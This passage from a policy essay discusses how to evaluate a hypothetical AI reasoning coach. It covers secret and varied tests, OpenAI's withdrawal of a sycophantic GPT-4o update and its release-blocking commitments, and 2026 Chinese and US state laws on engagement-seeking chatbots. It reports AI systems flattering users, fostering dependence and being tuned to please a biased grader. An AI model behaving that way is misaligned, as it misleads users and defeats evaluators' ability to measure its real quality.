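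The argument depends on the developer not knowing what is in the evaluator's test. In a small company, the same people may write the test and tune the coach, which removes the benefit. This is another reason to have somebody outside the team hold the test and report only an overall result.

The model also assumes that a higher score on a task always reflects real improvement at that task. Hiding the tasks therefore discourages narrow training but doesn't fix bad grading. If a secret test relies on a judge that favours long answers, a coach tuned to write long answers will still pass. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that secret tests are also harder for outsiders to audit.

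Varying the grading method deals with this problem better. Forethought proposes a public set of tests for "epistemic virtues" in AI systems, such as calibration and resistance to sycophancy, and hopes that developers will use them in training. Because that would encourage developers to optimize for the particular metrics, Forethought briefly suggests sometimes varying the evaluation methods, but it offers no detailed design or trial.

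The coach's developers might have teachers mark users' written arguments in one round, and in the next ask users to find a flaw planted in someone else's argument. A coach that had learned to please the teachers would gain little in the second round. Results from different methods aren't directly comparable, so the developers should also keep one small test unchanged to track the trend. Forethought's tests examine the AI system, not its users, so they can't replace the delayed test.

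### Who can stop a release

A warning is useful only if someone has the authority to act on it. When OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025, the tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress.

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it could block a launch over behaviour problems, including problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing by experts, and to block a launch on qualitative evidence "even when metrics like A/B testing look good." It planned an earlier trial with volunteers for some releases, and said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

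OpenAI's promise to act on qualitative evidence is probably the most important, because in April it had let good A/B results outweigh its testers' doubts. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people tire of, but it is less reassuring because a user who has come to depend on the coach for every judgement may be satisfied for years.

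Published rules of behaviour are not enough without tests. OpenAI's rules, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the update, and OpenAI concluded that stated goals need strong evaluations to support them. In its 2025 statement on engagement, the company plays down time spent but not return visits, so it could still prefer a version that people find hard to stop using. OpenAI enforces these commitments itself and can revise them.

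The coach's developers could write a release rule before they see any results. They might release a new version only if the trial rules out a loss of more than 0.1 standard deviations, no group named in advance has clearly gotten worse, and every objection from a tester has a written answer. The person who applies the rule should not have a bonus that depends on return visits.

### Laws on engagement-seeking design

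Some rules on engagement have outside enforcers. Most of them protect minors or the users of companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner.

China's measures on human-like AI services took effect on July 15, 2026. Five government agencies issued them, including the Cyberspace Administration of China (Economic Information Daily, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026). Just Security reports that Article 8 forbids providers from "excessively catering to users" in ways that induce emotional dependence or addiction, and that providers must remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Chinese regulators enforce the measures, and providers are liable for breaches (Duball, *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*). The measures apply to services that imitate human traits to provide continuing emotional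 interaction (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026), so a coach that only questions people about tram lines would probably fall outside them.

In the United States, the states have acted first. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares twelve state laws. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were in force by September 2026, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Ten of the twelve give providers extra duties when the user is a minor, generally including reasonable measures against manipulative or engagement-maximizing design, such as offering points or rewards. A coach that gave a fourteen-year-old a badge for each change of mind might well break such a rule. Most of the laws cover only chatbots that act like people and sustain a relationship, but five, including Colorado's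 and Connecticut's, cover any bot that simulates human conversation.

The Hawaii Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026) became law on July 14. Its stated purpose is to protect consumers and minors from "manipulative, deceptive, or unsafe design practices" in conversational AI. The attorney general and the Office of Consumer Protection will probably enforce it, since Civil Beat's *SB 3001* (2026) lists both among the act's subjects, along with unfair-practices law.

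New York has since passed a stricter law that, from January 1, 2027, bans a dozen kinds of "unsafe" chatbot features for users under 18. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) adds that the ban protects users whose age the company hasn't checked, and that the attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. The law covers generative AI systems that give "ongoing, adaptive responses" in natural language, whether or not they are marketed as companions. It exempts some single-purpose tools, such as those for customer service or research assistance, but only if they can't respond on other topics. The law could easily cover a reasoning coach that will discuss any claim a user brings.

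Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that California's governor signed legislation in September 2026 requiring chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove them, and submit to an independent audit. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, describe a California law signed the same month that requires operators either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors. If a coach's developers don't want to check ages, they would therefore have to design the whole coach for children.

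These laws address manipulation, dependence and risks to children, so a coach could comply with them and still teach its users nothing. For adults, the main legal constraint may be ordinary consumer protection law. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI under such laws in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults.
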